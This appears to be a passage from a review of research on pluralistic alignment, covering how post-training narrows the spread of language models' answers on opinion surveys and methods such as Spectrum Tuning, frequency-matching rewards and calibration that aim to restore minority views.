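Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population agree with it. An opinion that 2% of people hold could easily fall outside that definition.

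A base model doesn't offer this kind of pluralism in a single reply, because it continues one writer's text and that writer usually has one view. Many samples together might cover the range. Post-trained models are better suited to it, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relays the argument that ordinary post-training is compatible with this pluralism, since long answers tend to include several perspectives. Size seems to help, since larger models more often gave both accounts of a disputed question in tests by Pan and colleagues. But a large model isn't required, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method for a single small model.

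Steerability matters most for imitating minority writers, and base models are good at it when the prompt contains examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples from one source, such as a person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict the next one. Across 76 comparisons between a post-trained model and its base, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. It did not similarly lower accuracy on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability.

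Post-training worsens log loss more than accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B predicted individuals' World Values Survey answers, post-training lowered accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised log loss from 1.50 to 4.10. When the post-trained model was wrong, it gave far less probability to the person's actual answer than the base model did. People whose opinions are unusual for their group are likely to give many of the answers the model misses.

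There is some evidence that size helps with steering. The compute-matched models of Ziems and colleagues matched described groups better as compute grew, but the Olmo comparison shows no such gain from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

For distributional pluralism, base models are again the better starting point, because their training rewards matching the frequencies in text. But the people who wrote that text are not a representative sample of any country. *SimBench* found that base models gain little from extra size above about 12 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more text from the population in question, which is also the most direct remedy for a dialect or opinion that the web underrepresents.

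### When accuracy costs spread

Training a model on survey answers may restore minority opinions, depending on what the training rewards. Rewarding correct predictions of individuals encourages the model to drop the minority answer. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes and 40% answers no, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two kinds of people. A model that always answers yes predicts 60% of individuals correctly. A model that answers yes 60% of the time, as it should, predicts only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% correctly.

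Ziaei found this trade-off in practice. DPO on 100,000 survey responses raised the accuracy of Tulu 3 70B from 49.7% to 57.9%, the highest in the study, but lowered its spread from 0.64 to 0.50. In Nigeria, the spread was only 0.11. Always choosing the most probable answer doesn't explain the low spread here, because sampling at a temperature of 1 changed only 3.7% of the model's predictions. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44.

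Survey training made some results worse, but it reduced the Wasserstein distance to the human answers from 0.69 to 0.55, because the model put its answers nearer to the centre of each country's distribution. A tester who reported only accuracy or average distance would have called the training a success.

Ziaei then tried reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewarding each answer by the share of people in the country who gave it. In the example above, always saying yes gets an average reward of 0.60 and matching the group gets 0.52, so this is equivalent to rewarding accuracy. The model's spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

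Ziaei recovered some of the lost spread by taking 5% of the answers from a 9-billion-parameter model without survey training. The spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Nigeria's spread rose from 0.13 to 0.36. But random noise would have a similar effect on spread. If a model answers 1 for every Nigerian on the question about wife-beating, replacing 5% of its answers with random numbers from 1 to 10 brings the spread to 59% of the human level. Recovering spread therefore doesn't help much unless the added answers also match the right people, or at least fall on the right options.

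### Rewarding the right frequencies

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, designed a reward that a model can't increase by always giving the majority's answer. The model answers the same prompt 64 times, and each answer x receives

2 × (target share of x − share of x among the other 63 answers)

If the targets are 40% "no" and 60% "yes", but the other answers are 10% "no" and 90% "yes", another "no" gets a reward of +0.6 and another "yes" gets −0.6. Both rewards are zero once the shares match their targets.

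Arabi and colleagues further trained a post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that stated a distribution, some of them from GlobalOpinionQA. On new prompts from the training tasks, this removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance alone would produce. It removed 61% to 72% on an unfamiliar task about book preferences, and 56% to 69% when the prompt left out the percentages and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell by 2.1 percentage points.

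Using a larger model did not make up for the lack of this training. On artificial distributions, larger models without it did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and on the survey tasks the trained model beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that had not received it.

The size of the reward mattered for rare answers. Arabi and colleagues also tested a simpler reward that recorded whether an answer was too common or too rare, but not by how much. It worked well except on distributions with many rare outcomes, where the median total variation distance was 0.60, against 0.10 with the full reward. With only 64 samples, an outcome with a true share of 0.1% looks too rare whenever it is missing from the other 63, so the simpler reward raises its share to about 1.1%. A method that preserves a 20% minority could therefore still badly distort a very small one.

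### Training on many people's answers

Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model and trains it on part of a collection of over 90 tasks, most of which have many valid answers. The collection includes individuals' survey responses, poems and random draws, and the remaining tasks are kept for testing. The model sees a description and several examples from one source, and learns to predict each example from those before it. Sorensen and colleagues tested this on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how far the models' answers were from the target distributions on seven new datasets, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

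| Training | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 |
| Ordinary post-training | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the post-trained model | 0.069 |

Ordinary post-training nearly tripled the divergence, but Spectrum Tuning brought it slightly below the base model's. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10, tied in 10 and lost in one. It also raised the total probability of valid answers from about 50% to over 90%, which solves one of the practical problems of using base models.

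The last row is encouraging because it suggests that post-training hides the range of human answers without erasing it. This agrees with Jang and colleagues, whose models could still describe distributions that they couldn't sample from. It fits less well with Ziaei's view that models no longer represent the variety within countries such as Nigeria, though averages over seven datasets could conceal such a loss in a few countries. On general tests, the tuned models did worse than ordinary post-trained ones and roughly as well as their base models. No one has yet shown whether the gain over the base model holds for larger models.

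Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, worked with single words. Ordinary text shows only one continuation of each sentence, so they used a set of 55 passages for which about 40 people had guessed each next word. They trained on these guesses and then compared the models' words with people's on passages held back from training:

| Training | GPT-2 (base) | Mistral 7B (post-trained) |
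|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The passage's real next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| People's most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One group of people against another | 0.443 | 0.443 |

These are total variation distances. Using all the guesses helped both models, but for GPT-2 the most common guess alone produced about nine tenths of the improvement. Most of GPT-2's gain came from predicting the majority better, which counts as much toward the average distance as recovering rare words does. Mistral gained more from the full set of guesses, but here too variety reduced accuracy on questions with one right answer.

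Groot and colleagues found that 16 guesses per word were enough for most of GPT-2's improvement, but 16 are too few for small minorities. A word that 5% of people would choose has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 guesses, and a word that 1% would choose has an 85% chance.

### Correcting percentages after the fact

A less demanding remedy adjusts the model's output instead of the model itself. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, collected answer distributions from 15 models and fitted a regression to predict each option's real share from the share the model gives it. If a model typically gives 60% when the real share is 35%, the regression lowers such figures. This raised the alignment score by 16.3 points out of 100 on average, and one to ten example distributions were enough. However, some groups' scores fell.

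Much of the gain may come from flattening the percentages into an even split. The regression's only input is a percentage, with no indication of which option or group it belongs to. If the model's percentages are uninformative, the safest correction is to return the same figure for every option. This seems to have happened on the World Values Survey, where nine of the 15 main results with no group in the prompt came out at exactly 80.3 after correction, although they had started anywhere from 46.5 to 75.3. Identical scores from such different starting points suggest that the corrected figures didn't depend on the models' percentages. Reporting the score of an even split alongside the corrected one would show whether any knowledge of the group remained.

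### Telling the model more about the person

Varying the prompt can also restore some spread in a post-trained model's answers. When Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description between simulated respondents, the distance from the real poll results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Shuffling the options can flatten answers towards an even split, so they also checked whether the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans followed the real gap. It did so more closely than before, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, which suggests that the added variation was not just noise. The stated percentages were still much more accurate.

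A richer description can help a model vary its answers from person to person. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models real people's complete answers to one psychological questionnaire and had the models fill in another as those people. On a six-question scale, the average entropy of Llama 3.1 70B's answers was 1.24 bits with no information about the person and 2.01 bits with answers from a personality questionnaire. The average for real people's answers was 2.20 bits.

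Without the extra information, the model never used the second or fourth of the five options, yet its answers had a similar variance to people's answers. Ziaei's measure of spread, based on the standard deviation, would not have shown this problem. A tester should also count how often each option appears.

Giving Llama more questionnaires as context also helped it predict particular people's scores. The correlation between its simulated scores and the same people's real scores averaged 0.20 with one questionnaire and 0.42 with fourteen. Raising the temperature above each model's default made the relationships between questionnaires less realistic in all three models that Lee and Wang tested. Results also differed among three Llama releases of the same size, 70 billion parameters, and the newest was the worst on two of the three main measures.

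Even richer material exists for a few people. Ziaei cites a study by Park and colleagues in which models were given transcripts of two-hour interviews. The models then reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Such context reduces the conflict between accuracy and spread, because a model given one person's reasons for disagreeing with the rest of a group can predict that disagreement without guessing. But the context has to come from the people being imitated, and members of small minorities are the hardest to recruit in large numbers.
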